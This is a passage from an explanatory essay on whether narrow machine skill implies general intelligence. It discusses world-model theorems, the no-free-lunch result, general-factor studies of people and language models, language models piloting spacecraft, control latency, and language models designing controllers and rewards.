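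An imperfect agent can change at the wrong place only where the two options are nearly equal. With δ at 0.1, it may take the worse option only if that option is at least 90 per cent as likely to succeed as the better one. That never happens in this table, so the agent still changes at 3. With δ at 0.4, it might change at 2. More attempts make the estimate finer. Each attempt adds two steps to the goal, getting back to the door and pushing it with a given result, so ten attempts need a depth of 21.

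For a probability of 0.5, the bound on the error works out as follows:

| Depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 2.24 |
| 11 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| 501 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

The values at depth 2 are uninformative, because any guess between 0 and 1 is within 0.5 of the truth. At depth 51 and δ = 0.1, the estimate must lie between about 0.39 and 0.61. Halving the error takes roughly four times the depth. The right-hand column is more surprising, because it shows that an agent must contain a fairly accurate model even to guarantee at least a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals 501 steps deep.

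The bound is much less useful for rare events. For a probability of 0.01 at depth 51, it allows an error of 0.021, about twice the probability. An agent could meet the theorem's standard while treating a one-in-a-hundred event as impossible. The accidents in which a machine encountered a condition its designers had ruled out were failures of knowledge about rare events.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on a randomly generated world with 20 states and five actions. The agents had learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 600, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell from 0.155 for the least experienced agents to 0.031 for the most experienced. The method worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. However, these agents already planned with a learned model, so the experiment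 supports the method for extracting a model but is not independent evidence that agents need one.

### Agents that look only one step ahead

A second theorem by Richens and colleagues covers agents whose goals concern only the next state. Such an agent can be optimal for every such goal without its choices revealing anything about how large any probability is.

Suppose that pulling one lever lights a lamp 90 per cent of the time and pulling another lights it 80 per cent of the time. The agent pulls the better lever, and would do the same if the figures were 2 per cent and 1 per cent. It needs to know which action is best for each result, but this ranking is compatible with any probability for either lever. The door bet instead makes the agent compare combinations of several attempts, and which combination is better depends on the probability.

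### Randomness and hidden states

The first theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and sees the whole state of the world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, with some trade-offs.

If an agent's choices can be random, δ must be below one half. An agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons would always achieve at least half the best success rate, but its choices would give no information about the model. Below that limit the model can still be recovered, though less precisely than from a deterministic agent. At depth 51, with P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the bound on the error rises from 0.11 to about 0.19 (calculated from Cifuentes's formula).

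The result for hidden states is odder, because it holds even in a world where every state looks the same to the agent. In the door bet, the agent must choose the right button at the start, but it can then wander at random, because it will eventually reach the door and push it often enough. There is no penalty in the theorem for taking a long time. The goal also refers to the true state of the door, so the agent could succeed without ever finding out that it had.

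Cifuentes acknowledges that the result might be false if slowness were penalised, and that an optimal agent might need no model of the hidden world if goals referred to what it observes instead of to hidden states. Pilots and landers work under time pressure and with imperfect sensors, so the extension fits their situation less closely than its title suggests.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, at least for agents that do not act at random. Suppose a perfect agent can choose between two goals: the sticking door opens once, or it stays shut s times in a row. When s is 3, the agent chooses the second goal, which has a probability of 0.34 against 0.30 for the first. When s is 4, it chooses the first. From those two choices alone, we can infer that the door opens with a probability between 0.28 and 0.32.

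### Narrow is not the same as short-sighted

Narrow systems do not have to be short-sighted to do without a world model. Rocket guidance plans the entire descent, to touchdown, but for only one kind of goal. A guidance computer may accept a new landing point, as Xombie's did in flight, but it cannot accept an instruction to circle the launch tower, hover for a while and then land on whichever pad is free.

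| System | How far ahead it looks | Range of goals | Does the first theorem require a world model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Not at all | One kind | No |
| Rocket guidance | To touchdown | One kind | No |
| An agent that wants only the best next state | One step | Many | No |
| The agent in Richens and colleagues' first theorem | Many steps | Many | Yes |

Rocket guidance contains a model because engineers chose to write the equations of motion into it. The first theorem would not rule out a guidance system without a model, and BMW's cams controlled an aircraft engine without predicting anything.

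The agent in the bottom row needs a world model. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour is possible without internal representations. Richens and colleagues conclude that general agents need a model, and that the difficulty of learning one is therefore no reason to avoid it. The theorem supports this conclusion for the finished policy. It does not show that engineers have to build a separate model or train one deliberately, since a policy trained by trial and error may come to contain the information anyway. It also does not show that the agent uses the model to plan.

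"General" also has a restricted meaning here, because the proof needs only a small family of goals like the door bet, all within one world whose rules never change. Earlier work by Richens and Everitt dealt with agents that adapt to changes in the world itself. Richens and colleagues infer that such agents need strictly more knowledge, namely of cause and effect. A pilot whose engines have just stopped, for example, must adapt to both a new goal and an aircraft that behaves differently.

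### A model is not enough

The converse does not hold. A system can contain an excellent world model and remain narrow, as rocket guidance does. A flight simulator predicts the results of almost anything a pilot might try, but it pursues no goals.

Richens and colleagues argue that an accurate model can, in principle, yield good policies for any well-defined goal. Deriving those policies can take a great deal of computing, however. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and are a perfect world model of the board, since they specify the exact result of every move, but nobody has been able to work out perfect play from them. Blackmore and colleagues likewise knew the equations of motion for a Mars landing but still needed a new procedure when the objective changed.

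All these theorems assume an exact goal supplied from outside. Choosing a goal, such as landing an aircraft on a river, is a separate ability, and even complete knowledge of transition probabilities does not provide it.

### No free lunch

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready published the *no-free-lunch theorem* for optimisation. It shows that every search method that never tries the same candidate twice performs equally well on average across all possible problems. This seems to threaten the idea of general ability.

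A tiny case is enough to see why. A machine has three settings, and each is either good (1) or bad (0). That makes eight possible machines:

000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110, 111

A search method may test two settings and succeeds if it finds a good one. Testing the first and second settings fails only on machines 000 and 001, and testing the second and third fails only on 000 and 100, so both methods succeed on six of the eight machines. Letting the first result determine which setting to test next does not help. The first setting tested is bad on four machines, and the next is bad on two of those four, so every method fails on exactly two machines.

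Real problems are not spread evenly over all the possibilities, which is the standard objection to citing the theorem as proof that general intelligence is impossible. In most of the functions that the theorem averages over, a candidate's score is unrelated to the scores of its neighbours. In real plants, neighbouring candidates usually have similar scores. For example, opening a throttle slightly further usually produces slightly more speed.

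A little regularity changes the result in the example. Suppose that real machines never switch between good and bad more than once along the row, which rules out 010 and 101. Testing the two end settings now succeeds on five of the six remaining machines, failing only on 000, while testing the first two settings succeeds on only four. Testing the ends is now the better method because it suits the machines that exist.

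Despite the objection, the theorem still shows that a method outperforms others only when its assumptions match the problems it is used on. The same holds for people, whose abilities suit a world of solid objects, other people and fairly stable causes. General intelligence in the working sense means doing well on a wide range of tasks, not on every conceivable problem, so it requires only that those tasks share enough structure to exploit.

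### Weighing all environments

If an even average is the wrong one, a measure of general intelligence has to say how much each problem should count. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed an answer in 2007:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum covers every environment μ that a computer program could simulate and whose total reward is limited. V(π, μ) is agent π's expected reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum.

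A thermostat does poorly on this measure. Imagine an environment that shows "cold" or "warm" equally often and rewards the agent for answering "heat" to "cold" and "off" to "warm". The thermostat scores 1. In a mirror-image environment with the rewards reversed, it scores 0. If each environment takes 10 bits to describe, each has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.001:

| Agent | First environment | Mirror image | Contribution to the sum |
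|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1 | 0 | 0.00098 |
| Always answers "heat" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00098 |
| Learns which answers bring a reward | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.00176 |

Any fixed rule scores a total of 1 across the pair. Only an agent that learns from its rewards can score higher, even if it wastes some early turns on experiments.

A chess engine does hardly better than the thermostat. Outside chess it is at best another fixed rule, since its designers gave it no way to learn what else might bring a reward. Even superhuman play at chess adds almost nothing to its total. Even if a program of only 1,000 bits (125 characters) could describe the game and an opponent, chess would have a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or roughly 10⁻³⁰¹. The thermostat could easily score higher than the engine, depending on what the engine does with input that is not a chess position.

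The exact scores mean little, though the verdict on narrowness may seem fair. As Ruffini notes, no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate an agent's score exactly. The weights also depend on the programming language. A language with a short built-in command for chess would give chess a large weight. Switching languages changes each complexity value by no more than a fixed number of bits, but a 20-bit change can multiply a weight by a million. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's complaint that no weighting of goals and environments is neutral therefore applies here too. The measure also ignores how much experience an agent had before the test, which François Chollet's rival measure takes into account.

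Zhu gives the generalist agent a more practical objective, which is to maximise its average reward across the environments and tasks it may actually encounter, such as handling objects in homes, shops and offices. Researchers can estimate this average by testing, but the result depends on who chooses the mix of environments and tasks. For example, a thermostat would do very well if most of the tasks involved heating rooms.

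## Whether skill on one task comes with skill on others

The choice of test tasks would matter less if skill at one task usually came with skill at the others, because almost any broad mix of tests would rank people or machines in much the same order. People's scores on mental tests roughly fit this pattern.

### The general factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A correlation expresses this tendency as a number, where 0 means no tendency and 1 means that two scores rise exactly in step. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) cites research that puts the average correlation across a wide range of mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. People with better verbal skills, for example, also tend to have better memories, better spatial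 skills and faster reactions.

The usual way to model this splits each score into two parts:

score = λg + s

Here g is the person's general ability, λ (the *loading*) is how strongly the test depends on it, and s is everything specific to that test, including luck. If all scores are in standard deviations and the specific parts are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, and g accounts for λ² of the variation in each test. Loadings of 0.69 give a correlation of 0.48 and a *general factor* that accounts for 48 per cent of the variation. In studies of people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50 per cent.

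A correlation of 0.48 supports a useful but loose prediction. Someone who scores two standard deviations above average on one test is in the top 2 or 3 per cent. The best guess for their score on a second test is 0.96 standard deviations above average, better than about 83 per cent of people. They have about an 86 per cent chance of scoring above average on the second test.

The model describes the correlations without explaining them. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes g as a statistical summary from g as a cause, such as a faster or more efficient brain. Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the summary can exist without the cause. Suppose people have a hundred small, unrelated abilities, and each test draws equally on fifty of them, chosen at random. Any two tests then share about 25 abilities, so their scores correlate at 25/50 = 0.5, which is the correlation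 psychologists find, even though nobody in this population has a general ability.

### Training one skill

If mental exercise strengthened general ability, lessons in a demanding game should improve schoolwork. Psychologists call it *near transfer* when learning one skill improves a closely related one, and *far transfer* when it improves a distant one. Being able to drive a second car after learning on the first is near transfer, while chess lessons that raised mathematics marks would be far transfer.

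Sala and Gobet (2017) pooled the available studies in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* and found that chess players scored half a standard deviation higher than non-players on overall cognitive ability, so the average player outscored about 69 per cent of non-players. Stronger players also tended to score higher than weaker ones. But people who do well on such tests may be more likely to take up chess and keep playing, so chess may not have made them cleverer.

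Experiments can separate the two explanations by giving some children lessons and comparing them with others. The comparison group matters a great deal. Children with a *passive* control group's timetable simply carry on as before, while an *active* control group gets some other new activity, which allows for the effects of novelty and of expecting to improve. These are the average gains, in standard deviations:

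| Training | Against passive controls | Against active controls |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Chess | 0.34, nearly all from passive controls | 0.10, from a single study |

Working-memory training, which exercises the ability to hold information in mind for a short time, improved children's performance on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations with either kind of control. But the benefit was limited to tasks similar to those they had practised.

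A later review, *Cognitive Training*, also reports effects close to zero for video games and exercise games. In sport, *There is No Supporting Evidence for a Far Transfer* reaches the same conclusion about general perceptual and cognitive training. Chess is the best-known example but one of the least well tested, and *Cognitive Training* found too few studies with active controls to settle whether chess skill carries over to other tasks. The experiments also followed children and adolescents through particular courses, so they don't show what many years of schooling might do.

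Most of these researchers favour an explanation that is more than a century old, Thorndike and Woodworth's common-elements theory. It holds that a skill transfers to the extent that two tasks share features. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* applies the theory to the classroom. A chess master knows tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces by sight, but hardly any of that knowledge helps with algebra.

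### Why the guess fails for a controller

An employer who learns that an applicant plays chess well can reasonably guess that the applicant will pick up bookkeeping faster than average. Chess lessons do not teach bookkeeping, but whatever made this person better at chess than other people may also help with bookkeeping. The guess is weaker if the skill came from coaching aimed at chess alone, just as a high exam mark is weak evidence of ability if the candidate memorised the answers.

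All of a controller's skill comes from work aimed at its task. A hundred autopilots may differ in how accurately they hold an altitude, but they would all score zero on a chess problem. Calculating a correlation requires scores that vary, so the correlation between altitude-holding and chess among autopilots is undefined rather than low. A more accurate autopilot is no more likely than a less accurate one to be able to do anything else.

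We can also make a second, stronger guess about people's skills, which does not depend on differences between them. Anyone who can land an airliner can read a menu, follow directions to a hotel and notice that a colleague is ill. Nobody becomes a pilot without first acquiring eyesight, language, memory and years of ordinary experience, so the rare skill guarantees the common ones. Engineers, however, can build a system that lands an airliner in fog without giving it language or any of the other common skills. Machines' feats probably mislead people so easily because we are used to seeing such feats only after years of general learning.

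Even transfer between similar tasks depends mostly on engineers, who have to choose new gains whenever they apply the three-term (PID) rule to a different plant.

### The same tests on language models

Unlike controllers, general-purpose models, which are mostly language models, can attempt almost any task that someone can put into words. Researchers can therefore test many models on many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and look for a general factor, as psychologists do with people.

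Ilić and Gignac did this with 591 language models and 12 tests of reasoning, reading, mathematics and specialist knowledge. The correlations were all positive and averaged 0.73, and the general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variation. Several later studies have found a similarly dominant factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) examined 156 models, Krakauer examined 19 with complete scores, and Louis Yiven Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) examined 96 configurations of recent models, counting each reasoning setting of a model separately.

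| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 74.5% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The last column mixes slightly different measures. Zhu's figure is a share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common, while the others are shares of all the variation. Even so, every figure is above the 40 to 50 per cent typical of people.

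Part of the gap comes from the tests. A benchmark can contain thousands of questions because a model does not get tired. Luck affects scores less on longer tests, which raises the correlations between them. When Ilić and Gignac used only the tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation fell to 0.63. Their battery also had no spatial tests, so it covered a narrower range than a good intelligence test for people.

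Researchers disagree about whether there is only one factor. The *ADELE technical blog* notes that an earlier study found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and attributes such conflicts partly to tests that do not cover the relevant abilities. That study included only 29 models. According to Kearns's *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), its three factors were correlated with one another.

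The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* seems to contradict all these studies. It argues that one skill often predicts similar skills in people, but not in AI. In one of its examples, researchers at Apple took a school arithmetic problem about picking kiwis and added the irrelevant detail that five of the kiwis were rather small. In 2025, they found that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered this way.

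Both findings can be true, because a correlation depends only on how models compare with one another. If ten models are all brilliant at algebra and all poor at counting, but rank in the same order on both, the two skills correlate perfectly. The general factor would then be as strong as possible, yet it would be wrong to infer from a model's algebra that it could count. We avoid this mistake with people because everyone shares certain ordinary skills, but nobody has shown that models have an equivalent set.

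### Date, size and shared data

A strong general factor could also arise because newer models are better at everything. Here are four invented models:

| Model | Released | Mathematics | History |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 2025 | 70 | 90 |
| D | 2025 | 80 | 80 |

Across all four models, the correlation between mathematics and history scores is 0.92. But within each year, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at history. The high overall correlation would not help a buyer choose between C and D.

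When Krakauer removed the trend over time from each benchmark and repeated the analysis, the largest component still accounted for 77 per cent of the variation, down from 90. Zhu's correction for release date lowered the share from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the margin of error on that drop included zero.

Size has a similar effect. Among Ilić and Gignac's models, the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and it rose most steeply up to about 10 billion parameters. *AI Cartography* (2026) also finds that a general factor related to size dominates benchmark results. Zhu reports that when Kearns corrected the scores for scale, the average correlation between them fell from 0.64 to 0.48, about the same as among people.

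These corrections may remove a real effect rather than a spurious one. If larger models acquire a general ability, correcting for size removes part of what the researchers wanted to measure. But a larger model might equally have room for more separate skills, as in Thomson's imaginary population, and the scores would look the same.

Shared training data is harder to correct for. Developers train nearly all language models on overlapping internet text, and Krakauer notes that they also work to improve scores on benchmarks they know about. Psychologists don't face this problem on the same scale, because parents don't raise children to outscore the previous generation on published tests. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether their factor reflects intelligence (the ability to solve new problems) or achievement (having learned a great deal).

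After removing the general component, Krakauer found that scores on hard mathematics and advanced science questions were still correlated, as were scores on school arithmetic and programming, but models that were unusually good at one pair tended to be worse at the other. The general component also seemed to weaken after September 2024, when developers began releasing models trained to reason at length. It accounted for 92 per cent of the variation among the models of 2023 and early 2024 but only 64 per cent among the later ones. There were only four later models, so the drop is weak evidence at most.

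### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, puts the general factor to practical use. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into a single scale, as Epoch AI explains. No model has taken every benchmark, and old benchmarks become useless once models get nearly everything right. The index gets round both problems by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In simplified form,

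expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply scores rise with capability. Take invented values of a = 0.1, a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and another with a difficulty of 160. A model with a capability of 150 should score 73 per cent on the first and 27 per cent on the second. If another model has taken only the harder benchmark and scored 27 per cent, the index can place it at 150 too.

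The formula assumes a single dimension of capability, so the evidence for one is how well the formula fits, not the existence of the index. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the formula predicts actual scores well, though the largest component accounts for only about half the variation across this wider set of benchmarks. Epoch AI gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and the correlation is hardly lower when the two test different subjects, such as mathematics and programming. In a stricter test by Zhu, a simple average of eleven benchmarks predicted 77 per cent of the variation in a twelfth that was left out of the calculation, when the twelfth was one of four meant to resemble paid work.

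Equal steps on the index need not be equal steps in ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where a rise from 85 to 100 does not really add the same amount of intelligence as a rise from 115 to 130.

The second-largest component in Epoch AI's analysis was barely distinguishable from noise, but a colleague of the author recognised it at once. Models that scored high on it were good at long computer tasks and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The author takes this as slight evidence about why the general factor exists. In the essay's "deep" world, developers can only raise one underlying ability, which improves everything at once. In its "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers pay to raise each one because customers want them all. The essay's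 example of the contingent world is AlphaGo, which mastered Go but gained no other skills. Early language models looked more like the deep world, because learning to predict text made them better at many language tasks than programs built for those tasks.

If the contingent view is right, a general-purpose model is closer to a large collection of narrow systems than it appears from its benchmark scores. Its skill at a task that nobody had paid to train it on would then be much harder to predict. The essay proposes testing models on unusual tasks that their training did not cover, though outsiders can't easily know which tasks those are.

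None of these studies included a chess engine or an autopilot. They found correlations among models whose developers set out to make them general, and adding a few hundred narrow systems to the sample would weaken those correlations considerably. A high score on one benchmark is therefore good evidence of other skills only if we already know the system is a general-purpose model.

### Flying a spacecraft by text

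A more direct test is to give a general-purpose model a controller's job. In *Large Language Models as Autonomous Spacecraft Operators in Kerbal Space Program*, Carrasco, Rodriguez-Fernandez and Linares (2025) had language models fly spacecraft in a video game with fairly realistic orbits. They entered a public contest in which a program steers one spacecraft towards another that evades it. In the version they studied most, the evading craft fires its engine at full thrust whenever the pursuer comes within a set distance.

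Their software turned the positions and velocities into a written prompt. The model replied with a thrust direction for each axis, such as forward, left and up, and the software passed the reply to the game. These are the average closest distances in that version of the chase, alongside published results for conventional controllers:

| Pilot | Average closest distance |
|---|---|
| Person | 6 m |
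| GPT-3.5 with a worked example in its prompt | 22 m |
| Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), trained on 25 recorded flights | 29 m |
| The simple program that made those recordings | 36 m |
| Model predictive controller | 48 m |
| Controller based on game theory | 61 m |
| GPT-3.5, trained on two human flights | 160 m |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 2,346 m |

So a model trained on text came closer than a predictive controller built for such manoeuvres. Both language models in the table are several generations old, and newer ones might do much better. Carrasco and colleagues' entries came second in two editions of the contest, behind programs that used conventional optimisation.

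Without the worked example, GPT-3.5 averaged 200 metres or more and failed in over a third of its runs, mostly by giving commands in the wrong form. The researchers had found that the model was poor at arithmetic with large numbers, so their software first worked out which way the pursuer was drifting relative to its target. The example then showed the model how to respond, by thrusting left if the craft was drifting right, thrusting up if it was drifting down, and continuing to thrust towards the target. This is a feedback rule written in plain English, and a few lines of ordinary code could follow it. The model did manage to apply the rule from one example, but people had already solved the control problem.

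The trained Llama model learned from a narrow system, the program in the fourth row, and on average came somewhat closer than that program did. The reinforcement-learning policy did terribly, partly because it would need millions of attempts and Kerbal Space Program cannot run many copies at high speed.

Distance was also only one part of the contest score, which penalised high speed, fuel use and time as well:

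(0.1 × distance)² + (0.5 × speed)^1.5 + (0.1 × fuel)^1.25 + 0.01 × time

Passing at 22 metres instead of 48 improves the score by about 18 points, but passing at 20 metres per second instead of stopping alongside worsens it by about 32. The distances alone therefore do not show which pilot flew best overall.

A language model can also supervise a spacecraft without steering it, a role closer to a mission controller's than an autopilot's. In *LLMSat* (2024), the model enters commands into the spacecraft's operating system and then stays idle until the next notification arrives. Ordinary software flies the spacecraft in between.

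### Two milliseconds per command

MonoRace's policy sends its motors 500 commands a second, which leaves 2 milliseconds for each. Carrasco and colleagues measured how long their models took to respond. The last column below applies the stability limit for proportional control, a doubling time of 0.69 times the delay:

| Model | Average response | 500 Hz commands sent meanwhile | Fastest doubling it could control |
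|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, trained on two human flights | 0.56 s | 279 | 0.39 s |
| GPT-3.5, untrained | 0.84 s | 420 | 0.58 s |
| Llama 3, trained on 25 flights | 3.3 s | 1,658 | 2.3 s |
| Llama 3, untrained | 8.6 s | 4,290 | 5.9 s |

The X-29's nose deviation doubles in about 0.12 seconds, so all four would lose control of the aircraft. A racing drone at top speed would travel nearly 16 metres before the fastest of them responded. In orbit, a delay of a few seconds does not make the craft unstable, but it reduces accuracy. Carrasco and colleagues describe the trained Llama models' movements as clunky and attribute this to the delay.

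These times depend on the hardware and, for GPT-3.5, on the internet connection, so they could fall. A faster version would still be limited by memory speed. A language model produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the computer normally has to read every parameter from memory. Eight billion parameters at two bytes each take up 16 gigabytes. A graphics card like the ones Carrasco and colleagues used reads about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so each token would take at least roughly 16 milliseconds, eight times the 2-millisecond limit. MonoRace's policy fits into 40 kilobytes.

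Compressing the parameters or spreading them over several processors shortens the time a model takes to produce each token. Some data-centre equipment that keeps the whole model in very fast memory can produce a token in less than 2 milliseconds, but it is far too heavy and uses far too much power for a drone. Making the model reason before it answers lengthens the response time, because it has to produce more tokens. GPT-3.5 flew best when it wrote out its reasoning, which must have made its replies longer.

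### Robots and chess

Robot designers ran into the same limit and split the job between a large, slow model and a small, fast one. The largest version of Google DeepMind's RT-2, a 2023 model that turns camera images and everyday-language instructions into robot arm movements, could issue only one to three commands a second. In Helix, which the robot maker Figure presented in 2025, a model with 7 billion parameters interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, and a network about ninety times smaller turns its output into movements 200 times a second. Autopilots have long used a similar arrangement, in which a slower control loop sets targets for a faster one.

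Researchers can also test transfer by experiment in robots, rather than infer it from benchmark correlations. In 2023, Google DeepMind and a large group of university laboratories pooled recordings from 22 types of robot and trained one policy, RT-1-X, on the combined data. In laboratories that had little data, it succeeded about 50 per cent more often than the method each laboratory had developed for its robot. Where a laboratory already had plenty of data, RT-1-X did no better than the same network trained on that robot's data alone, and only a much larger model benefited from the combined data.

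So learning on one robot can help another. But the tasks had a lot in common, since most involved an arm picking up and moving objects. This is near transfer, which the common-elements theory would predict.

Gato, a Google DeepMind model from 2022, attempted a much wider range of tasks. A single network with about 1.2 billion parameters played Atari games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. Its developers kept the network fairly small so that it could respond in time to control the arm. Gato reached at least half of expert performance on more than 450 of 604 control tasks. It had learned most of these tasks by imitating recordings of specialist programs, each trained on its own task. Its breadth therefore depended on hundreds of narrow systems, and half of an expert's score would be a poor result for any of them.

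Chess removes the time pressure, since a player can think for minutes. In August 2025, eight general-purpose language models played a knockout tournament on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning contests. OpenAI's o3 beat xAI's Grok 4 in the final by four games to nil. In an earlier round, one of o3's opponents lost because it repeatedly failed to find a legal move. Dedicated chess engines don't have that problem because their designers build the rules into them. o3 was also far weaker than Stockfish, a dedicated engine that runs on an ordinary laptop, though later models may well play better.

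The same type of network can have narrow or broad skills, depending on how it is trained. Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network that underlies language models, on ten million chess games that Stockfish had evaluated. With 270 million parameters and no search through future moves, it reached grandmaster level in fast games against people online. It cannot write a sentence, because it was trained on only one kind of data, with one objective.

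### General models as designers

A language model does not have to meet the 2-millisecond limit if it designs the controller that does the flying. It can spend hours on the design, as an engineer would.

Writing a good reward for reinforcement learning is difficult, as MAVLab found with its drones. Eureka, a system that researchers at Nvidia and several universities presented in 2023, used GPT-4 to automate this step. GPT-4 received the simulator's source code and a description of the task, and wrote sixteen candidate rewards as short programs. Eureka trained a policy with each one, then prompted GPT-4 with the results to write improved versions, and repeated this for several rounds.

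Policies trained on reward functions written by GPT-4 outperformed those trained on experts' reward functions on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks, which covered ten types of robot. The average improvement was 52 per cent on a normalised scale. Each finished policy was an ordinary narrow controller that could do only one task and contained no language model.

People still built the simulators, the training algorithm and the robots, described each task, and wrote the measure of success that Eureka used to compare its candidate rewards. GPT-4 turned a clear goal into a reward that could be used for training. Its advantage probably also came partly from the number of attempts, since few engineers would write and test dozens of rewards for one task.

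In DrEureka, a 2024 follow-up, the model also chose the ranges for domain randomisation, which MAVLab's engineers had set by hand for their drone. A real four-legged robot walked 34 per cent faster with the resulting policy than with the one human designers had tuned. A real robot is a better test than a simulated one, because a reward that exploits a mistake in the simulator fails outside it.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, applies the same approach to programs in general. Language models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores each version, and the models then work from the best ones. One result was a short rule for assigning computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which the company says recovers an average of 0.7 per cent of its worldwide computing resources. The rule does only this one task. Google's engineers chose the problem,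 wrote the test that scored the candidates and decided to put the rule into service. They preferred it to a neural network partly because they could read it.

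## Four inferences from narrow success

People agree that a drone can outfly a human champion and that a computer can time an engine's spark better than a driver with a lever, but they disagree about what follows. They have drawn four conclusions, each of which needs further premises about what intelligence is or how it develops. The third, that we can do without generality, has a weaker and a stronger form.

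### A step towards general intelligence

The most popular conclusion is also the most optimistic:

- Premise: a machine now does something that used to require human intelligence.
- Premise: narrow and general intelligence lie on one path, so any gain in ability is movement along it.
- Conclusion: the machine is a step towards general intelligence.

*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell 2021) reports that commentators hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution, IBM described its quiz-playing system Watson as a first step into a new era of computing, and others called OpenAI's language model GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil gave a fuller version in 2005, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel quote. He expected engineers to keep refining and combining narrow programs, whose domains would broaden until they matched the human range.

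The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the *first-step fallacy*, a term he took from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. The monkey is a few metres closer, but more climbing will never get it there. Calling something a first step towards a goal assumes that the same method can reach the goal, and success at the first step is no evidence of that.

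Dreyfus thought common sense was the obstacle further along, and Mitchell agrees. The expert systems of the 1980s were programs built from rules that human experts had written down. These programs failed in unfamiliar situations because the experts also relied on everyday knowledge that they didn't realise they were using and so never wrote down.

Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for doubting that a computer could move a mechanical arm fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024, a Google DeepMind robot won 13 of 29 table-tennis matches against people, though it lost to all the advanced players. Dreyfus was wrong about what a machine could do, but the robot does not refute his objection, because it can only play table tennis.

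The history of controllers counts against the premise of a single path. Engineers have used the three-term rule for about a century and have made controllers faster, cheaper and more accurate, but a modern altitude hold still can't do any job unrelated to altitude. Rocket guidance needed a new proof when the objective changed. On this evidence, improving a narrow system normally produces a better narrow system.

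Language models are a harder case for Dreyfus, because their developers trained them mainly on one narrow objective. The Yale Review describes the procedure. The model receives a piece of text with the last word missing and gives a probability for every word that might come next. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actual next word more probable. The usual quantity to minimise is

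loss = −ln p(actual next word)

If the model gives the right word a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.30. At 0.5, it is 0.69. The loss is a single number, like the speed error in a cruise control system.

The text, however, covers practically every subject. One of the magazine's examples is an unfinished sentence about a professor who gave a student a lower grade than he "deserved", where supplying the last word takes grammar and a little knowledge of how grades work. Continuing a proof or a printed chess game takes different knowledge. A narrow objective therefore does not make a task bounded. Next-word prediction has the fixed objective, inputs and actions of a bounded task, but its conditions range over nearly everything people have written about.

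That makes GPT-3 look different from the other two examples on Mitchell's list. A better Deep Blue would only have played better chess, whereas GPT-3's successors could write working software and answer questions in most academic subjects. AI systems have also won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The people who called GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence were at least partly right, though they could not have known it from its performance at the time. The useful sign was that one system was improving at many tasks at once, including some nobody had trained it for.

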